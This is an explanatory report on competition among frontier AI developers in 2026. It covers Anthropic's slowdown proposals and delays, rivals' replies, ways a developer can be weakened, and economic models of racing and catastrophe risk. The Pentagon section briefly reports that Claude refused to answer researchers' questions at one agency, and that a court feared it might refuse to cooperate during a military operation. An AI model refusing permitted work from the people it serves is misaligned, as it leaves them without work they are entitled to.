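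Amodei's plan had three steps. Every developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which doesn't require it to slow down. Amodei wanted developers to coordinate any slowdown so that they could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Gan's formula would predict this preference for a joint delay over a unilateral one.

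His rivals' replies were friendly but mostly vague:

- Altman agreed, and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. He added that companies needn't wait for an exemption from competition law before starting work on shared standards.
- Musk wrote "Dario is right". Anthropic is a large customer of his data centres, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out.
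- Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and that the details still needed work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.
- Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

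Of these replies, only Altman's committed a rival to anything new. The governments were less welcoming. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The White House later arranged a voluntary accord with several developers in support of outside checks.

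Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the call to slow down came from the company in the lead. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position could benefit the leader, but it would also give the companies behind a reason to object, and Musk and Hassabis didn't. They may have been sincerely worried, or they may have found it easy to agree because the call didn't yet require anything of them.

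### What has happened since October

At the end of November, Anthropic slowed down unilaterally. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models and would wait 14 days before using any new model to help develop its successors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, no incident prompted the delay, and staff used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems.

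Anthropic had a competitive reason not to do this. It warned investors in its October prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Tech Trenches quotes it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model, the sacrifice is modest, because a six-week delay in reaching AGI would lower the chance of winning for one of three equal developers from 33% to about 31%.

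The 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI could improve itself. Six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks.

Another problem is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches, which is sceptical of the company's motives, accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But it objects that only Anthropic can decide when the delay is over, and that the company released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The delay affected a future model and didn't interrupt the sales on which investors were about to judge the company.

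Google showed no public sign of following. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker and useful mainly for its dates, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases are weak evidence about Google's current pace, because companies usually train models months before releasing them. Google could have slowed its training in September and still released all four.

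OpenAI responded to the same pressures by proposing shared limits. In the essay it published on 30 November, hours after Amodei's, it suggested that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing certain thresholds of capability. The proposal would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and OpenAI promised to publish its own results. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the figures are hard to compare between developers, that outsiders can't check them, and that the essay doesn't explain who would enforce the limits.

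In 2026 developers slowed down unilaterally, but only for weeks at a time and mostly after accidents. No company is known to have slowed down because another one did, though rivals did copy a promise to admit evaluators, which is much easier than delaying.

### What experts think racing will do

A company's conduct is limited evidence of how dangerous competition is, so some researchers have asked experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks from AI and explained their ratings, read one another's anonymous answers, and could then revise their ratings. They had to assume that governments and companies would continue their existing practices and add no new safeguards.

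"Competitive dynamics" scored 3.49 on a severity scale from 1 to 5, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years (95% confidence interval: 12.0% to 21.6%), compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or, much less severely, more than $100 billion in financial losses, so these percentages can't be compared with the chances of extinction in the models of racing.

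The study offers little evidence that racing causes carelessness, because its question already defined competitive dynamics as a race among developers or states that increases the risk of their releasing unsafe systems. The experts judged how much harm such a race would do, and they did so before the accidents and pauses of 2026. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of beliefs.

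When the experts assumed that people would adopt practical safeguards, their estimate of the chance that competition would cause a catastrophe fell to 10% or less. Their estimate for the centralisation of power stayed above 10%. If the experts are right, these safeguards would do more to reduce the danger from a race than to prevent a few people from gaining too much power, which matters for anyone who hopes to make AI safer by removing competitors.

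### Whether a careful developer should stay in the race

Anthropic's leaders build AI even though they believe it could be catastrophic. They argue that a careful developer should stay at the frontier because less careful ones would lead if it left. According to the February 2026 policy, which relies on this participation argument, developers who paused "would lose their ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

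The argument for a careful developer taking part in the race assumes that other companies are likely to build AGI soon whether or not it does. It also assumes that the developer is more careful than whoever would replace it, and will remain so under commercial pressure. Finally, the developer must be able to do some good at the frontier that it couldn't do elsewhere, and that good must outweigh the harm from any extra speed its participation adds to the race.

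Amodei argues that a company at the frontier can do good through what he calls a "Race to the Top". It can publish safety methods for others to use, show that responsible practices are affordable and compete for staff who care about them. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. He believes Anthropic has in this way made AI less dangerous than it would have been without the company.

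OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators on the same day, but keeping the promise has proved harder. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

Amodei writes that a leading company has more influence over others, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also concedes that a company can influence its rivals without leading, just less powerfully. Mowshowitz uses both concessions to argue that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, and that it could set the same good example from second place. He also considers Anthropic's own standards far too low, so he sees little benefit in other companies rising to meet them.

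The origins of OpenAI and Anthropic support the complaint about speed, because the founders of each could have used the participation argument to justify adding another competitor. If every developer considers itself the most careful, that argument gives all of them a reason to race, even though most of them must be wrong.

In January, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz objected to Amodei's claim that others would go ahead whatever Anthropic did. Amodei's greatest fear about stopping is that authoritarian states would build AI first. AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to exploit. This is a better argument for all the American companies to slow down than for Anthropic alone to leave the race, since Chinese companies could still draw on OpenAI's models.

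Anthropic's departure might nevertheless make it easier to stop the other developers. An agreement to slow down would need fewer signatures, and each developer would have fewer rivals to monitor. A company that gave up an enormous business because it thought the work was too dangerous would also be more convincing than one that issued warnings while selling its shares. But Anthropic's rivals might ignore the warning, hire its researchers and rent its chips. Anthropic would then have given up its influence and helped the companies it trusted least move faster.

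The February revision is awkward for the participation argument. Anthropic entered the race to be more careful than its competitors, then weakened its firmest promise partly because those competitors might be careless. Its defenders can reply that a promise to pause does little good if the company that keeps it loses its influence. That may be true, but the same reasoning could excuse almost any relaxation, so the argument depends on the company being willing to stop at some point. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would recognise that moment if it came.

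Developers' internal schedules from before and after a rival's pause would be the most useful new evidence, and could settle much of this. If OpenAI and Google bring their next training runs forward because Anthropic has delayed its own, that would support the fear that less careful companies take over when a careful one holds back. If they delay theirs too, a developer can slow the race by slowing down. If they change nothing, Anthropic probably isn't making them hurry either, which would weaken its critics' main complaint. Evaluators who work inside several companies could see these schedules and compare the companies' precautions by a common standard. At present, the belief that Anthropic is the most careful rests too much on what Anthropic publishes about itself.

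Anthropic's policy requires it to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. If it ever decides that the risk from systems like its own is high, but goes ahead partly because other developers pose the same danger anyway, it must explain in the report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Such a report would be much stronger evidence of rivalry's effect than the February revision, because it would record a danger that Anthropic had accepted on account of its rivals.

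## How a developer can be removed or weakened

The developers' pauses in 2026 were mostly their own choice. A developer can also lose its place in the race because investors stop funding it, a richer company hires its researchers, or a government bans its products. The effect on the race depends largely on who gets its staff, chips, customers and technology.

### Running out of money

Now that Anthropic can sell shares to the public, OpenAI is the largest developer that still depends on private investors. In September 2026 it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of October, some investors had reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares, and OpenAI had cut its target to about $20 billion, as Dina reported in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026). On 1 December it was still looking for investors, at a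 lower valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had given them more time to join, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting. The $11 billion OpenAI raised in November was probably part of this round.

OpenAI's losses give investors reason to hesitate. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, including share-based pay. That is 24 times Anthropic's loss, the ratio Pejic gave, so his comparison was fair. The $10.9 billion in other reports evidently excludes share-based pay.

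OpenAI has also put off its own listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027, which could delay Amazon's conditional $35 billion. OpenAI plans to borrow too, but Exame notes that it has no credit rating from the main agencies, which could make loans more expensive.

Still, OpenAI doesn't seem close to bankruptcy. Excluding Amazon's $35 billion, investors committed $87 billion in March, about eight times the adjusted loss for the third quarter. This comparison is rough because OpenAI has already spent some of the money and an operating loss differs from cash spent. The company told investors that it expects revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. The more immediate danger is the weakening that Pejic predicts, because OpenAI may have to buy less compute than Google and Anthropic.

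Price cuts add to the financial pressure on developers that depend on investors. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* reports that in summer 2026 the large American developers started offering discounts of up to 75% on access to their models. It describes such a price war as a bet that the survivors will dominate the market and collect monopoly profits. Google can pay for the discounts with its advertising profits, but OpenAI has to ask investors for the money.

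### What happens to the assets in a bust

OpenAI could run into trouble alone, or investors could lose faith in the whole industry. Investors came closer to losing faith in November, when the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in a week, according to Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026).

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US telecoms regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the American railways could let the dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The United States had three railway booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. In the most dramatic of these, construction spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP, according to Fortune (2026). Many lines had borrowed to build and couldn't pay their debts when investment stopped, but their track was still useful to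 anyone who could afford to buy it. J.P. Morgan's syndicate, for example, combined bankrupt railways into the Southern Railway. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's mileage, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

The comparison with AI is plausible because in AI, too, only some firms have their own profits. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could keep spending through a bust, at least for a while. OpenAI probably couldn't keep up with them, nor could Anthropic if its share price collapsed.

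The likely buyers of a failing developer already own much of it. Sharma points out in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (2026) that Amazon's stake in Anthropic alone added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. If a developer failed, its shareholders would write off gains like these, and cloud companies would lose one of their biggest customers. Sharma fears that such cross-holdings would spread one firm's failure to others. That weakens Wheeler's argument somewhat, since the strongest firms would be poorer just when their rivals were cheap. But a buyer needs cash, and Amazon's shops and data centres would still produce it after the paper gains had gone.

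The Indian Express' *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don’t grieve just yet* argues more hopefully that a bust would help newcomers. It imagines a "good bust" in which other people put idle data centres to use, just as the fibre-optic cable left over from the dot-com boom later made internet access cheap. It also argues that scarcity favours developers who use resources efficiently, as DeepSeek did when it learned to build capable models with fewer chips.

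Kshirsagar agrees that earlier busts left something useful behind, but doubts that an AI bust would. Railway track and fibre lasted for decades, whereas he estimates that AI chips are useful for one to three years. A newcomer that bought a bankrupt company's two-year-old chips would compete with companies that had the latest ones. He thinks only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have enough cash to keep replacing their hardware.

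He may be too pessimistic about the chips. Large cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years, so they evidently expect them to stay useful for longer than he thinks. If a bust slowed the arrival of new chips, the old ones would keep their value for longer. The buildings and power connections would outlast several generations of chips. A newcomer could use all this to run models cheaply for customers, but it would struggle to train a model that beat Google's.

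Open-weight models are the most durable thing a failed developer could leave behind, because nobody can repossess them. Kshirsagar suggests that they could play the role that fibre played after the dot-com crash. They would protect customers from a monopolist's prices, because customers could always run an older model themselves. But few companies could afford to train new models after a bust.

A government might also rescue a failing developer. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, then backed away from the idea after a public outcry. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* argues against any such rescue because AI companies aren't like banks, whose failure can bring down the rest of the economy, and because bailouts encourage recklessness. Its economic case is strong. But refusing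 a rescue might leave fewer developers, which the institute would presumably also oppose, since it campaigns against monopolies.

### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

A rich company can take over most of what matters in a developer without buying it. Inflection AI was a Californian start-up whose chatbot, Pi, competed with ChatGPT. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others, and it was building a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia chips with the cloud company CoreWeave. On 7 March 2024 it announced a model that it considered nearly as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

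Twelve days later, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of Inflection's three founders, and most of its roughly 70 employees followed. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to use its models, and Inflection used the money to repay its investors. Inflection kept its name, its models and Pi, but stopped competing at the frontier and began selling AI to businesses.

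Inflection's researchers went to Microsoft, which relied on OpenAI for its best models. The deal could therefore have replaced a small competitor with a much richer one, but it hasn't really done so. Microsoft put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI and began training its own models, though Open Markets Institute observes that these models are not widely used.

Google made a similar deal with Character.AI in August 2024, and this one helped a developer already near the front. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had left Google to found the company, which lets people talk to invented characters. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehired both founders, along with about 30 of its roughly 130 employees. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Gemini. Character.AI kept its users but stopped training large models from scratch and built on other companies'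 open-weight models instead.

Both deals reduced the number of companies trying to build the best models, but no company went bankrupt or sold a controlling stake, so the number still in business did not change.

### A revolt inside the company

OpenAI came close to losing nearly all its staff in November 2023. On Friday the 17th, the board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest. By Monday morning, Microsoft had announced it would hire both men to lead a new research group.

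More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Some employees also had a financial reason to sign, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board.

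If the employees had left, Microsoft would have had almost everything it needed to replace OpenAI. It already ran the data centres on which OpenAI trained its models, and it had a licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's customers might have spread across more companies. Over 100 of them reportedly contacted Anthropic that weekend, and others approached Google. OpenAI's board had asked Anthropic about a merger, according to press reports at the time, but the two companies did not merge.

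The crisis showed that formal control over a developer gives little power if the staff can leave together. OpenAI's board had the legal right to choose its chief executive, but it couldn't stop the employees from taking their knowledge to a company with enough chips to use it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might run into the same problem.

OpenAI later lost many senior people, but they went to different companies. Sutskever left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left that year and started Thinking Machines Lab. Others joined Anthropic. These gradual departures gave OpenAI more competitors, whereas a mass departure in 2023 would have sent most of its researchers to one company.

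### Exclusion by a government

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon later insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

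When the negotiations failed, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of its own systems and its contractors' work. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March 2026. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials cite that order of events as evidence that the Pentagon decided first and looked for reasons afterwards.

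Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found the designation under section 3252 of Title 10, a military procurement law, to be unlawful. She called it retaliation, as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

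The courts ruled differently partly because they applied different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive but decided that FASCSA, unlike the procurement law, doesn't require one. The court found it sufficient that the Pentagon reasonably feared Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that one possible operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA also requires malice.

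The two courts, however, contradict each other on free speech. Judge Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, while the appeals court attributed the designation to the failed negotiations and found "no causal connection" with the criticism, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

In October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the case, and the FASCSA designation stands unless Anthropic wins. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026). On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny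 Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think this one has a better chance than most, given the dissent and the conflict with California.

So far the dispute has weakened Anthropic only slightly. The Pentagon stopped using its products and told some contractors to remove them from certain systems. Within about a day of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, so a rival quickly took over some of the work. But Anthropic kept its researchers, chips and models, and the $200 million contract was worth little more than 1% of its third-quarter revenue. The larger commercial risk is that contractors will stop using Claude altogether, because that is easier than separating their government work from everything else.

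The legal precedent may matter more than the lost sales. The appeals court relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. Every developer trains its own models and most update them, so a future administration could use the same reasoning against any of them. The former officials warn that developers will be reluctant to adopt safeguards if the Pentagon can exclude them for any it dislikes, so the threat alone could change how developers behave.

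### Cut-off by a supplier

Companies that build products on someone else's model can lose access to it when they change owners. Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding program, offered its users OpenAI's models among others. SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought Cursor in 2026, so OpenAI would have been supplying a direct competitor if it had continued to provide its models. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access, and proposed 12 November as the date.

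This move weakened a competitor's new subsidiary but removed no one from the race, because Cursor is not a frontier developer. OpenAI also lost a customer. Cursor's users could switch to another company's model, and Cursor has its own coding model, which it built on one of Moonshot's open-weight models. This is an example of how published models protect a company from its suppliers.

An earlier case was easier to reverse. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude held by Windsurf, a competitor of Cursor, because OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the company. The purchase fell through. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers in a licensing deal worth $2.4 billion, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. Anthropic restored access after Cognition's purchase, but the researchers stayed at Google.

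A frontier developer would suffer much more if it lost its compute. Anthropic rents chips from Google and Musk's data centres, so two of its competitors could in principle decline to renew its contracts and use the chips themselves. Anthropic pays them a great deal and Google owns part of it, which gives them good reasons to renew. Those reasons would be weaker if either company believed a few more months of compute would decide who reached AGI first.

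### Litigation

A court could also have undone OpenAI's present structure. In 2024 Musk sued the company, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had persuaded him to donate about $38 million to a charity and then turned it into a business for their own benefit. He later demanded up to $134 billion from OpenAI and its co-defendant Microsoft. He also asked the court to remove Altman and reverse OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit.

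The demand for money was the smaller threat to OpenAI, because Musk eventually asked for it to go to OpenAI's non-profit, which already controls the business. Undoing the conversion would have done more damage, because investors had bought shares in a for-profit company and SoftBank had made much of its 2025 investment conditional on the restructuring. A ruling for Musk could have cut OpenAI off from the capital it needed to compete with other developers, including Musk's own company.

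Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late. He said he would appeal. The lawsuit doesn't seem to have weakened OpenAI much. The company spent two years defending itself, but it continued to raise record sums while the case was pending.

### Who receives the resources, and whether they come back

| Route | Case | Who gained, or stood to gain | Whether the loss can be reversed |
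|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of capital | OpenAI, from autumn 2026 | Competitors with cash of their own | Yes, if investors return before the company sells its assets or loses its staff |
| Hiring and licensing | Inflection and Character.AI, 2024 | Microsoft and Google gained researchers and licences | Hardly, because the start-ups no longer have the teams |
| Internal revolt | OpenAI, 2023 | Microsoft would have gained nearly the whole staff | Yes, and OpenAI reversed it before the staff moved |
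| Government exclusion | Anthropic, 2026 | Rival suppliers gained military customers | Yes, through the courts or a change of policy |
| Supplier's cut-off | Windsurf, 2025, and Cursor, 2026 | Other model makers could gain customers | Yes, as Windsurf's case showed |
| Litigation | Musk against OpenAI, 2024 to 2026 | OpenAI's non-profit would have gained money, and competitors an advantage | Partly, on appeal |

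Customers come back fairly easily. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 lasted about 18 days in June 2026, and Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 47% in the following quarter. Chip owners rent to whoever will pay, so a developer that recovers its finances can rent chips again. A research team is much harder to rebuild, because its members know how to work together and soon have new employers, shares and projects. Inflection and Character.AI, the two companies that stopped competing at the frontier, had both lost the people who trained their models.

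This hasn't happened to a developer as large as OpenAI or Anthropic, but the ways a developer can be weakened can reinforce one another. If OpenAI had to accept a much lower valuation, its employees' shares would lose value and competitors could hire them more cheaply. If they left, investors would worry more. Microsoft already has a licence to OpenAI's technology that runs into the 2030s, so it wouldn't have to buy the company to benefit. OpenAI could then keep running ChatGPT for more than a billion people long after it stopped competing to build AGI.

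## How one competitor fewer changes speed and safety

If OpenAI stopped competing to build AGI, other companies would hire its researchers and rent its chips. Some economists who model the race assume that the remaining developers divide up those resources, while others assume that each developer keeps only the compute it already had. In most of the models, a race with fewer developers is slower and safer, but the size of the effect varies a lot. In a few, losing a competitor makes things worse, sometimes because of which competitor leaves.

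### When the remaining developers take over the resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety makes an existential catastrophe ("doom") less likely, but it delays AGI and lowers the firm's chance of reaching it first.

The main result on the number of firms assumes that the industry has a fixed pool of resources. If the pool held 12 units, four firms would have 3 each, and if one left, the other three would have 4 each. The total stays the same, so the danger changes only because the firms divide their resources differently between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the pool goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom when it arrives.

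With fewer competitors, each firm has less to gain by going faster. One of two equal firms already has a 50% chance of winning, so going faster can add at most 50 percentage points, whereas one of ten equal firms can add up to 90. Removing a firm therefore makes the others more careful, even though they become richer.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms, above which they race even though they expect the race to leave them worse off. Suppose, for example, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, doom would mean a loss of 400 for every firm, and the chance of doom is 10%. Each of two equal firms can expect 45 from the prize and a loss of 40 from doom, for a net gain of 5. With three firms, each expects only 30 from the prize, so it loses 10 on average. None of them drops out because, as in Tan's model, a firm that left the race would still be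 exposed to doom. The example keeps the chance of doom constant, but in the paper it rises with the number of firms, which makes a crowded race even less attractive.

Giving every firm more money and chips always brings AGI closer, but it lowers the risk of doom only below the critical size. Above that size, it raises the risk.

The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, explains in an article about the paper that, in the first case, firms with few competitors can use some of the extra resources for safety. The second case probably depends on how much a firm gains from delay. Above the critical size, the arrival of AGI is bad for the average firm, so each has some reason to go slowly and put it off. But if every firm has plenty of chips, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so a firm that goes slowly gains very little time and has less reason to hold back.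 Below the critical size, firms are impatient for AGI. Having plenty of chips shortens the wait, so they can take more care.

By restricting access to chips, a government could therefore make a crowded race safer but a race between two firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That advice depends on getting the number below the critical size, which nobody knows for the real industry. The critical size depends on how bad doom would be, how likely it is and how much the winner would gain, which people disagree about most.

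### When each developer keeps its own compute

Gan instead assumes that each developer has its own compute, and that adding or removing one leaves the others' compute unchanged. The hurdle in the table is again the safety benefit a developer requires before accepting another month's delay.

| Developers | Hurdle per month | Share of compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
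|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Each developer's departure has a larger effect than the one before. Five developers behave like four, because Gan's model reserves 5% of compute for safety and four developers already spend the rest on research. Going from four to three lowers the chance of catastrophe by 6 percentage points, and going from three to two lowers it by 22. A single developer would have no rival to beat and would bear the industry's whole loss. Gan's formula then gives the same result as a common rule on speed, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

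Reducing the advantage of a head start could also make catastrophe much less likely, without removing a competitor. If a head start improved a developer's chance of winning only half as much as Gan assumes, three developers would face a 49% chance of catastrophe, slightly less than two face under Gan's assumption. Anything that made it easier for customers to switch to a later model might have this effect.

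In Gan's model, little would change if the survivors took over the departed developer's chips. Two racing developers spend only 11% of their compute on research because going faster would be too dangerous. With 50% more compute each, they could do the same research with about 7%. Extra chips would speed up only developers that were already using every chip they could, as happens in the model when four or five are racing. Real developers may be closer to that position. Anthropic and OpenAI both ran short of compute in 2026, although much of the shortage was in serving customers.

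A more important assumption is that, at a given pace, the industry is equally dangerous however many developers it has. If three developers would each cause a third of the danger, two would each cause half. This lets Gan isolate the effect on incentives, but it is an odd description of accidents, because three companies training dangerous models have more chances to lose control of one than two companies do.

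Gan therefore tries a version in which each developer adds a fixed amount of danger at a given pace. His formula puts the hurdle at about 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. The hurdle peaks at three because adding developers has two opposing effects. Each developer has more rivals to take the prize from, but the prize is a smaller part of what the whole industry is worth. In this version, the fraction of its own harm that each developer counts stays the same as the number of developers grows.

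In this version, if one of four developers left the race, the other three would speed up slightly. The total risk would still fall, because there would be one fewer source of danger. In Gan's calculations, it falls with every departure from five developers down to one, though he warns that this is a numerical result and might not hold for other values.

### Exceptions to the pattern

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more teams usually means more danger. If losing is as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1) and capabilities range from 0 to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

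| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 67% |
| Three | 67% | 75% |
| Four | 75% | 80% |

However, an extra team can make the race safer if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 1, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 63%. But if capabilities range from 0 to 3, talent and money count for much more than cutting corners, and a third team lowers the chance from 8.3% to 7.4%. This is because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, and a very capable team can take every precaution and still expect to win. A third team also lowers the danger if teams hardly mind losing. In these cases, removing a competitor would make the race slightly more dangerous, but the danger is smallest when talent counts for that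 much.

Polborn (2025) models players competing in an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. The competition becomes dangerous once there are two players, but surprisingly, each additional player makes the group less reckless. A year later, he and two co-authors found the opposite in the model with a fixed pool of resources. This disagreement is a good reason not to trust any one model on whether four developers are worse than three. In both models, though, a race of two is more dangerous than no race.

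In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also compare competition with monopoly. In their model, two firms improve their technology until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. The danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so it ends when the second firm stops. They show that the frontier always advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the frontier advances no further than a firm would take it if that firm kept wrongly expecting its rival to stop at any moment.

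In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm's market share depends on how far ahead it is. With the values they use, competitors stop at a technology level of about 3.5, and a firm whose rival never got started stops at about 1.9. The cumulative chance of disaster is 78% with competition and 44% without. The monopolist still takes a large risk because better technology is profitable even without a rival. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for the upper limit extends to more than two firms, because each firm can stop knowing that the others will see it and stop too.

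A rival can also make a firm delay its release. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each release a possibly unsafe AI now or test it and release it later. The first to release gets more of the market, which can cause both to release too early. But a firm that waits learns from the other's experience, especially if their technologies are similar. When private testing is unreliable, each firm may prefer to let the other find out whether the product is safe, and fewer firms release early than would maximise their joint profits.

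If one of the two left, the other would no longer have a rival to learn from and might release its product sooner. This applies only to dangers that people can discover and then undo, because Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product. A flawed medical chatbot fits that description better than an AI that has escaped its developer's control.

### Which competitor leaves

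The models so far mostly treat developers as identical, but real developers differ, and Armstrong's model can show why that matters. In the earlier example, Team A has a capability of 0.9, Team B has 0.6, and their enmity is 0.5. Team A wins with a 40% chance of disaster. Suppose there is also a Team C, with a capability of 0.55, and all three teams know one another's capabilities.

If C leaves, nothing changes, because A was worried about B, its nearest rival. If B leaves, A's lead grows from 0.3 to 0.35, and the chance of disaster falls to 30%. But if A, the strongest team, leaves, B is only 0.05 ahead of C. B has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

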